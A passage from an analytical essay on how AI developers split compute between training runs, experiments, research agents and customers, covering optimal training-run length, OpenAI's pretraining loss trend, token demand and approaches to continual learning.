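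Greenblatt adds that companies can avoid some of these hard decisions by training smaller models. They lose some performance, but they can train more often and learn from each run. He thinks companies already do this, partly because several very large runs went badly and partly because algorithms are improving so fast. If automated research sped up algorithmic progress further, companies might have more reason to keep models small and iterate quickly. Each final run would then use less compute, but companies would train new models more often.

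### Who expects a shift toward training

Few people have argued that automated research will move compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI makes a similar argument, that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, but does not apply it to automation.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company with AI researchers would not use its training compute to run them, because it would still need to train the next generation of agents. By the article's own extremely rough guesses, about 60 per cent of the company's compute would go to serving customers, 30 per cent to training the next model and 10 per cent to experiments.

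Training would then get three times as much compute as experiments, a far higher ratio than Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest. However, the article presents this as a sensible way to divide compute, not as a result of automation. Dean's estimate for 2024 puts the ratio even higher, so the article may assume that companies will keep dividing compute much as they do now.

No published forecast appears to estimate how much compute automated research would shift from experiments to training. The AI Futures Model and GATE would need changes to produce such an estimate, and Dean forecasts a shift in the opposite direction.

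## Why better methods still have to be trained into a model

Automated researchers could discover better training methods much faster than people do, but most such discoveries are useful only once a company trains a model with them. Suppose researchers make three discoveries between January and May, such as a better mix of training data, and each halves the compute it takes to reach a given capability. Software efficiency has then risen eightfold, but the model the company sells is no better until the company trains again.

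Faster research makes this stock of untrained improvements grow faster. The arithmetic implies that the company should then train more often but in shorter runs, so training's share of the chips could go up or down.

### Which improvements need a training run

| Improvement | What the company must do to use it |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining data, model design or optimizer | Pretrain a new model |
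| Better reinforcement learning tasks or methods | Post-train again, starting from an existing base model |
| Faster serving code, better tools or better prompts | Nothing more, because these work with the current model |

Some ways of making inference cheaper require training. Better serving code can make an existing model cheaper to run, but a company that wants to replace a large model with a small one that matches it has to train the small model first.

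Pretraining improvements have been large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public model designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so a company could accumulate both kinds and apply them in the same run, for a combined gain of about 44 times.

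The figures may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from nearly everything, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make larger runs possible. They also mention Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many data improvements simply by testing different datasets. If so, automated research might produce many more improvements that can only be used in a new pretraining run.

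Improvements that don't require pretraining a new model reach users sooner. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5, for example. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of individual innovations in fine-tuning, prompting and tools. In particular domains, a single innovation often improved performance as much as five times more training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundred times more.

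### How long a training run should last

Suppose a company has a fixed cluster of chips and wants the best possible model by a certain date. The training run uses whatever methods exist on the day it starts. If the company starts later, it can use better methods, but the run gets less compute because there is less time left to train.

If software efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g* and the run lasts *T* years, then

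effective compute = constant × T × e^(−gT)

Adding a day to a training run of T days raises its compute by a fraction 1/T, but the methods are then a day older, which makes them less efficient by a fraction *g*. The best length is T = 1/g, where the two effects balance. For methods that improve tenfold a year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 per year, and the best run lasts 0.43 years.

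Epoch AI used the same reasoning in *The Longest Training Run* (2022) to conclude that training runs longer than about 14 to 15 months would do worse than runs that started later with better chips and algorithms.

The table gives the best length for three rates of progress. It also compares a company that trains one model a year, and uses the cluster for experiments the rest of the time, with a company that starts a new run as soon as the last one ends.

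| Yearly improvement in methods | Best length of a run | Cluster's time spent on training, one run a year | Runs a year if the cluster always trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10.9 months | 91% | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 5.2 months | 43% | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 2.6 months | 22% | 4.6 |

The best length for a training run therefore doesn't determine how much of a cluster's time goes to training. When methods improve a hundredfold a year, a company that trains each model for the best length could spend 22 per cent of the cluster's time on training or all of it, depending on how many models it wants.

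If a company is always training and each run is the best length, methods improve by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, during each run. The next run uses the improved methods and the same amount of compute, so it has 2.7 times the effective compute of the last one. Faster research makes these improvements more frequent but no larger. If the company skipped every other run, each new model would have 7.4 times the effective compute of the one before, and half of the cluster's time would be free for experiments. This might suit a company that finds it expensive to test and release a model.

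Getting the length of a training run somewhat wrong does little harm. A run half as long as the best one yields about 18 per cent less effective compute, and a run twice as long yields about 26 per cent less. But a company that didn't adjust after a large change in the pace of research would lose a lot. Suppose methods had been improving threefold a year and automated research suddenly raised this to a hundredfold. A company about to start an 11-month run could instead spend more than eight months on experiments and then train for 2.6 months. It would finish on the same day with nearly six times the effective compute.

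The prospect of better methods can be a reason to spend compute on research instead of training for a while, but not forever. Methods will keep improving, so a company that always waits for better ones never gets a new model. It could lose a lot by using its old model in the meantime if competitors keep releasing better ones, or if the old model is doing the company's research.

In the long run, the delay between discovering a method and using it doesn't change the simple rule for dividing chips between training and experiments. The delay reduces the benefit of better methods by the same factor at every split, provided that the split affects how good the methods are but not how fast they keep improving.

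Growth in the number of chips also favors shorter training runs, if a run can use only the chips the company had when the run started. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. If its methods also improved threefold in a year, waiting a year would give it 12 times as much effective compute per day of training, and the best length for a run would be 4.8 months. If its methods improved tenfold, the best length would be 3.3 months.

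Real runs seem to be about this long. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, gw (2026) reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, and Epoch AI estimated three to five and a half months for GPT-4.5. This is only weak evidence that companies follow the rule, because they might also keep runs short to beat a competitor's release or to waste less compute if a run fails.

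### How much retraining slows automated research

The time it takes to train a model could also limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Forethought studies a possible feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, which makes the AI better at research, which leads to further improvements. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, and lists months-long training runs as one of two major obstacles to it. (The other is a shortage of compute for experiments.)

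In one of Forethought's examples, software takes a month to double in quality when AI first automates all AI research, and each later doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. The next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If this continued without limit, the infinite series of doublings would be over in about 81 days, before a three-month training run that began on the first day had finished.

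The example assumes that every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. This is reasonable for faster serving code, which lets the same chips run more copies of an existing AI. But if an improvement has to wait for a training run, the AI working on the next doubling is no better than the one that worked on the last. Progress might then speed up in steps, each time a new model finishes training.

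Forethought replies that better algorithms also make training faster. In the past, efficiency gains have shortened the time needed to reach a given capability, so companies could keep shortening their training runs as progress accelerates. Forethought concludes that retraining would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating.

This reply seems right but incomplete, because a company can't use the same gain in full both to shorten training and to increase effective compute. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company can match its last model in a quarter of the time, train for just as long with four times the effective compute, or train for half as long with twice the effective compute. A loop that relies on ever shorter runs therefore gains less from each round than Forethought's example implies.

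Forethought estimates that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, which by the 1/g rule makes the best run about 8.7 months long. Its rough guess is that automated research might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The best run would then last between 1.4 and 2.9 months and use about a sixth to a third as much compute on the same cluster. Better methods would make up for the lost compute in about three months. The delay from training matters most if progress becomes so fast that the best run would last only a few days. Each update to a model's weights depends on the one before, which limits how much extra chips can shorten a run, and the company also needs time to check what it has trained.

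In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model, which had left out the time it takes to retrain AI systems with new algorithms. The revised version simulates the leading AI model's training run, so that software improvements take effect through training. Takeoff is the period after AI automates coding, when progress could become very fast. The project finds that the change reduces the chance of very fast takeoffs and makes takeoff "somewhat slower" overall.

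One of the project's forecasters thinks the model may still leave out similar delays, because real AI research has many more steps that must happen one after another. This forecaster added a 25 per cent chance that such a bottleneck makes the next stage of takeoff last at least six months. That stage runs from the automated coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

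The AI Futures Project made the change partly to study policies that would slow AI development by limiting compute. A model in which discoveries take effect immediately would be poorly suited to studying such policies. If a policy restricted only large training runs, for example, researchers could keep finding better methods during the restriction, and the first large run afterward would use all of them at once.

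### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

OpenAI may already have gone through something like this, though not because of any policy. In November 2026 it published unusually good data on its pretraining. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should track progress by pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) and use it to set shared safety standards.

The loss measures how well a base model predicts text before any post-training. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a text, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

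OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

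Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training compute grows, would suggest a slowdown.

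gw suggests that OpenAI had been accumulating improvements and then used them all at once, a less dramatic explanation than AI having made pretraining research seven times as fast. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. Once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could also use the chips it had added since its last successful attempt.

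Such a stock could be very large. If methods improve threefold a year, two years of research make training nine times as efficient. If they improve tenfold a year, training becomes a hundred times as efficient over the same period. The loss could therefore drop suddenly even if research had progressed steadily.

OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI writes that the model "brings together years of research" in pretraining and other areas. An AI Futures Project forecaster also mentions rumours of a "pretraining overhang" that might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. gw does not claim to be sure of this explanation, but thinks METR should have included it as the leading one.

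If the drop came from a stock of old discoveries, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used them up, whereas if AI has permanently sped up research, the fast decline could continue. OpenAI has an unreleased model with a still lower loss, but its lower loss may come from the same stock, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027, in which case the stock might start growing again just as quickly.

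Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may be an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss even if the model is no better. According to the newsletter, such problems probably don't explain the acceleration.

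### What the loss data leave out

OpenAI's chart can't show how much a company gains from a larger training run, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.85 and the next has 0.80. The company might have trained the second model with ten times as much compute and the same methods, or with the same compute and methods ten times as good. The first possibility would be evidence for using more compute for training, and the second for using more for experiments. According to gw, compute grew and methods improved together, so their contributions are hard to separate even if you know the dates of the runs.

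The chart also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. OpenAI's models became far more capable over that time, mostly through post-training and reasoning. A company can evidently leave pretraining improvements unused for a long time if post-training gives it larger gains for less compute. GPT-5's small training run fits this pattern, which suggests that a growing stock of unused pretraining improvements does not by itself force a company to start a large run.

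Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's pretraining loss. At the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) did not depend on a lower pretraining loss.

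By this estimate, about half of the recent gains could have reached users without a better base model. Those gains might still have required a lot of training compute, since reinforcement learning can be a large part of a final run. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a December research note from METR. According to the note, OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend, but two broad indices of AI capability, including Epoch AI's, do not. To explain this gap, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they write while reasoning. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

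Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development, and notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

A more useful test would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Davidson (2026) proposes one in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like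 this.

However, some methods help more in larger runs, so part of the apparent gain may come from the increase in compute. To check, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. For a company with a fixed cluster, the best training run would last 10 months if the yearly gain were 3.3 times, and 13 months if it were 2.5 times.

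## Competition from AI researchers and customers for the same chips

Training can grow relative to experiments and still end up with a smaller share of a company's chips, because AI researchers and customers use chips too. The table shows a hypothetical company whose stock of chips triples, while the number of chips running experiments for every chip training a model for use falls from three to two.

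| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 15,000 chips | 36,000 chips |
| Experiments | 45,000 | 72,000 |
| Agent compute | 5,000 | 57,000 |
| Customers | 35,000 | 135,000 |
| All uses | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Training's share of training and experiments | 25% | 33% |
| Training's share of R&D compute | 23% | 22% |
| Training's share of all compute | 15% | 12% |

Although its share of the total falls, training has 2.4 times as many chips as before, so the company's next model can still be much larger than its last.

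### How many chips AI researchers need

Dean's projection holds agent compute at 6 per cent of all compute throughout 2027 to save chips for experiments, but that share still provides more labour as the company grows. It runs 300,000 copies of the AI early in 2027, each writing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Total output rises 3.7-fold with 2.5 times as many chips, largely because better methods shrink the model from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion.

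Even so, 6 per cent may be too small a share for agents. Ho and Whitfill estimate that 1 per cent more experiment compute raises research output by about 0.67 per cent. If labour accounts for the other 0.33 and agents do all of it, a company should give agents half as many chips as experiments. Agents and experiments together take 41 per cent of compute in Dean's figures for late 2027. At that ratio, agents would get about 14 per cent of all compute and experiments about 27 per cent. Dean's split of 6 and 35 is best only if 1 per cent more agent compute adds about a sixth as much to research output as 1 per cent more experiment compute. That is possible if labour and experiments are complements, or if hundreds of thousands of agents often duplicate each other's work.

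OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices for outside customers. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day.

Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on serving its models is 50 per cent, so $2,400 of use at list price might cost OpenAI $1,200, enough to rent 25 chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour. If 2,000 researchers (an invented number) each used this much on 250 days a year, the chips would cost $600 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

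The true share could be several times higher, because a median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend. Anthropic's figure for one week of July 2026 was 12 per cent of R&D compute, or about 8 per cent of all its compute if R&D was two-thirds of the total. That is twice what Dean projected for 2026, though the figure may include experiments that the agents launched.

### More agents or a better model

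A company that wants more research done can run more copies of its current model or train a better one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for experiments, inference compute for running AI agents, and training compute. The first two help find better algorithms. Training compute and those algorithms together produce a more capable model, which then helps find the next algorithms. A shortage of any of the three kinds of compute can weaken this feedback loop. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by around 9 per cent.

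In Tadepalli's model, which covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, AI gets better at research in two ways: it can do a larger share of the tasks, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Research output is

[α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, X is the labour that agents supply and L is the labour of human researchers. In this formula, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which makes tasks complements. (The formula applies until agents are spread so thinly that people do better to rejoin them on automated tasks.) Putting numbers in shows how agent compute compares with a better model:

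| Share of tasks AI can do | Agents' labour, relative to people's | Research output, relative to people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 4.3 times |
| 50% | 20 times | 4.8 times |
| 50% | Unlimited | 5.9 times |
| 60% | 10 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 11 times |
| 90% | 20 times | 20 times |

When AI can do half the tasks, doubling the agents' chips raises research output by only 11 per cent, because people still have to do the other half. Training a model that can do 60 per cent of the tasks helps as much as running unlimited agents that can do half. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, doubling the agents' chips nearly doubles research output. Running agents could therefore be a poor use of chips for years and then become a very good one, which is a reason to doubt that agents' share of compute will stay at 6 per cent once AI does nearly all of the research.

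Dean's objection still applies because this formula leaves out experiments. If there were too few chips to test the agents' ideas, doubling the number of agents would achieve much less.

### Whether training should cost as much as serving customers

Epoch AI argues that a company should use roughly as much compute to train its models as to run them, because it can often replace one with the other. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one and takes less compute to run, and a better-trained model needs fewer attempts to solve a problem.

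An equal split is cheapest when ten times as much training cuts inference tenfold. In Epoch AI's example, a company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference can then use 10 for each and get the same performance for 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101. If instead the company has to multiply training compute by 10^m to divide inference compute by 10^n, the rule becomes

training's share of the two = n ÷ (m + n)

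The evidence for such trades comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 survey of techniques. The table applies the rule to the largest trade they list for each technique, treating the rate of exchange as constant throughout.

| Technique | Extra training | Inference saved | Training's best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 16 times | 5 times | 37% |
| Searching fewer moves in a game | 40 times | 40 times | 50% |
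| Fewer attempts, when answers are costly to check | 10 times | 28 times | 59% |
| Fewer attempts, when answers are cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 67% |

These shares support Epoch AI's conclusion that neither use should exceed the other by a factor of ten. They don't support exact parity.

The argument also implies that more requests from customers can increase the demand for training. Suppose the company in the example, which uses 10 zettaFLOP for training and 10 for inference, expects four times as many requests. If it trained its next model with the same compute as the last, inference would rise to 40 zettaFLOP and the total to 50. If it doubled the training compute, each answer would need half as much inference, so the company would use 20 zettaFLOP for training and 20 for inference. The total would be 40, and training would still be half of it.

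This works only if the company predicts the growth in demand. Once it has trained the model, unexpected customers increase only inference compute, and in the example training's share would drop from 50 to 20 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledges that the assumption of perfect foresight is false in practice, but thinks the argument is more likely to fail because companies have run out of ways to reduce inference compute by training more. For example, once a company has made its model as small as it can, more training can't reduce the compute needed for each answer. Inference may also face tighter limits on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from memory.

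In 2024, final training runs took about 22 per cent of what OpenAI spent on those runs and on serving customers combined. Spending in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and customers, but this doesn't show that as much went to final runs as to customers, because final runs were probably only a small part of R&D.

### When demand for tokens outruns supply

Unexpected growth in demand may currently be normal. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples each year.

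To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were running the large open model Kimi K2.6. They could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long coding sessions. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but might already be too few if most were long.

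The demand figures are poorly supported. They rest partly on the total tokens that Google and other providers process, which include tokens from small, cheap models. The upper figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at the biggest technology companies. Supply for agents has also grown faster than Epoch AI forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

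In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans considers the shortage of early 2026 temporary. He attributes it to sudden demand for one use, software development, and expects new data centres and more efficient inference to relieve it. He may be right about prices, but if AI becomes as useful in other office work as it is in coding, another, larger shortage could follow.

Epoch AI expects that in a chip shortage, the price of large models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Companies may also work harder to make models cheaper to serve, including by training those smaller ones.

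### How customers pay for training

Serving customers takes chips away from training today, but the revenue helps pay for the chips that train later models. At a gross margin of 50 per cent, chip time that costs a dollar sells for two dollars. One dollar covers that chip time, and the other could rent the same amount for training or experiments, ignoring salaries and other costs. A company with paying customers waiting for chip time can therefore train more later by giving up some training now.

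Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave for competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. A company that runs short has to find chips quickly, and one option is to take them from its own R&D.

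A company that gives up too much training risks losing customers to a competitor with a better model. Anthropic's growth shows how much revenue a good model can bring in. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for frontier models surged, particularly for coding and agents. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in the hourly price of GPUs that year. This rise makes training more expensive for every company that rents them.

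Investors respond to the same prospects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest AI companies plan to build infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits could cover. It suggests, based on Anthropic's case, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If investors pay in advance and someone can supply the chips, a company faces less of a trade-off between serving customers and training.

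### Projections to 2030

Leading companies can still take chips from other users, but perhaps not for long. In an Epoch AI illustration, two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. After that, extra chips for customers or agents would increasingly have to come from training or experiments.

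Forecasts of how much compute will serve customers differ widely. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will make up more than half of all AI compute by 2030. Dean projects that the leading company will use a shrinking share of its compute to serve customers, falling to 13 per cent by late 2027, though the amount would still grow from the equivalent of 75,000 H100s in 2024 to about 2 million. Both could be right, because McKinsey's figure covers the whole industry and Dean's covers a single company in a race.

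Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects, from trends up to 2025, that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. Epoch AI thought inference was unlikely to limit this growth, partly because a single frontier run occupied only about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed capacity while it ran. But it expected that capacity to grow only 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold over five years. A run of the same length in 2030 would occupy about 39 per cent of the world's capacity, leaving much less for customers, experiments and competitors' training runs.

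Capacity has grown faster than that so far. If it tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the figure for 2030 would be about 10 per cent. A company could also use fewer chips by spreading the same training compute over a longer run. A run three times as long would need only a third of the chips, but its methods would be further out of date by the end.

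## What continual learning is and how it could work

Most of the work that chips do for customers doesn't change the model. An accountant who joins a firm soon learns which clients pay late and which mistakes keep coming back, and does the job better after six months than in the first week. A language model that does the same job for six months has the same weights at the end as at the start. It can learn a lot within one conversation, but it loses this when the conversation ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

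A system with continual learning would keep improving from its own experience. Companies could build one in at least four ways, and only two would mainly use training compute.

| Form | What holds the learning | Main use of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval | Files or databases outside the model | Inference |
| Very long context | The model's working memory for one customer | Inference |
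| Periodic central retraining | The weights of one shared model | Training |
| Frequent weight updates | Shared weights, or separate weights for each customer | Training |

Researchers used to reserve the term "continual learning" for changes to a model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) extends it to lasting improvements from notes and stored skills. Letting a model think longer about one question doesn't count, because it doesn't make the system better at the next one.

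### Notes and retrieval

The simplest way to give a model a memory is to let it write notes. After a task, the model writes a short summary of what went well or badly, and software saves it. When a new task arrives, the software looks for relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. This is already common. As *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes, chatbots keep profiles of their users, and coding agents load a file of project instructions at the start of each session.

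The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) turn feedback on each finished task into short written insights and look them up later. The feedback can be as simple as "right" or "wrong". Insights written by one model also helped a different model. A company could therefore keep these insights when it switches to a newer model, whereas changes to a model's weights apply only to that model.

Writing and rereading notes takes inference compute, which counts as deployment compute for a customer's agent and as agent compute for a company's own research agents.

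Notes work well for recording facts, such as where a firm keeps its invoices, but they may be a poor way to pass on skills. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and leave written advice for the next beginner. The comparison somewhat understates how useful notes are to language models, which already have many of the skills their notes refer to.

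### Very long context

A company could also let a conversation go on for months. Everything the model had read and written would stay in its context window, the text it can take in at once. For each token in the window, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Researchers call this store the KV cache. The weights never change, but the model can use anything in the window, often after seeing only a few examples.

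The cache can get very big. Patel puts it at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta. At that rate, a 300-page book (about 128,000 tokens) takes 41 gigabytes. A worker who reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill about 2 terabytes in six months, roughly 14 times the size of the model itself. Each new token also takes more computation as the context grows, because the model compares it with all the earlier ones. Newer designs store less or compare each token with only some of the earlier ones. Agents can also take notes by summarising old material when the window fills up.

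So far, leaving everything in context seems to work at least as well as more elaborate memory. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategy games. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, so a system that learns from the early tasks should do better on the later ones.

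Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard compares 12 systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranks first, with an average reward of 0.196 at a cost of $30. The same model running in Claude Code, a coding agent, earned 0.185 for $39. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* calls the benchmark's results for dedicated memory products "humbling". However, the gaps at the top are small, and stronger models have since come out. Each field also has only about 50 tasks, far fewer than a worker does in six months.

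Test-time training can store a long context in a model's weights instead of its cache. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model processes about 1,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk, an algorithm adjusts some of the weights to make the model better at predicting that text. The model can attend directly to only the last 8,000 tokens, so older text affects its predictions only through the changed weights. To preserve what the model had already learned, the updates change only the last quarter of its layers, and each of these layers also has a set of weights that stays fixed. The original training prepares the model for these updates by optimising how well it predicts text after them.

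This model, with 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, predicted text slightly better than one that attends to all the earlier text, and ran 2.7 times as fast. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) presents a newer method for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. A model using this method can still find a hidden passkey more than 90 per cent of the time in texts eight times as long as those it trained on.

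Test-time training is hard to classify as training or inference because the system may keep or discard the changes to its weights. It makes more sense to count it as inference if the system discards the changes at the end of the session, since it is then a way to read a long document with less compute. If the system keeps the changes for the next day's work, the same computation trains a model for use. The rule that Erben and colleagues propose for regulators would seem to count both cases as training, because it includes any computation that contributes directly to updating a deployed model's weights.

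### Periodic central retraining

A company can also put what its model learns on the job into the next version. It collects records of how people used the model, picks out instructive successes and failures, and turns them into training examples or practice tasks. It then trains the model on these, tests the result and gives the new version to every customer. Companies already release new versions every few months. Retraining monthly or weekly would look more like continual learning, even if each update worked the same way.

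In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a suggestion from Beren Millidge, who also writes about AI. Specialised agents would do jobs, and a "hive mind" model would regularly absorb what they had learned. One reader replied that the agents could manage this process themselves by noticing that they lacked a skill, building practice tasks for it and retraining the shared model. Even if they needed a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies working at once might still learn it sooner.

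Periodic retraining uses training compute, and each round is in effect another final training run. Sorting through the records and building practice tasks also uses some inference compute.

The main drawback is that every customer gets the same model. A firm would not want its confidential procedures in weights that its competitors also use. Anything the model learned about that firm's clients would still have to stay in notes or context.

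### Frequent weight updates

Some systems learn from their users much sooner. A user accepts or rejects the model's work, and an algorithm soon adjusts the weights used for later requests. According to Patel, the coding tool Cursor does this with the model that suggests edits as programmers type. That model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *CLaaS* (2026) applies the idea to models behind an ordinary chat interface, and stores past experience so that the model can learn more from each piece of feedback.

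Cursor's users all teach the model the same thing. Patel hasn't seen a model learn different things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions provide too little data for current training methods.

Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to serve. A chip can normally load a model's weights once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time, but not if every customer has a different model. Storing 10,000 full copies of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 petabytes, while 10,000 add-ons, each a hundredth of the model's size, take about 14 terabytes. The first products that learn separately for each customer will therefore probably change only a small part of the model.

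*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the biggest burden of learning after release is the loss of certification, not chip time. Benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests all apply to one specific set of weights, so a company may have to repeat them after every update. It could perhaps do this every day for one shared model, but for 10,000 separate models it would need cheap automatic tests or strict limits on how much an update can change.

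Frequent updates use training compute whether the weights are shared or separate. As in other reinforcement learning, much of the chip time may go to generating the attempts that the model learns from.

### Why learning new things erases old ones

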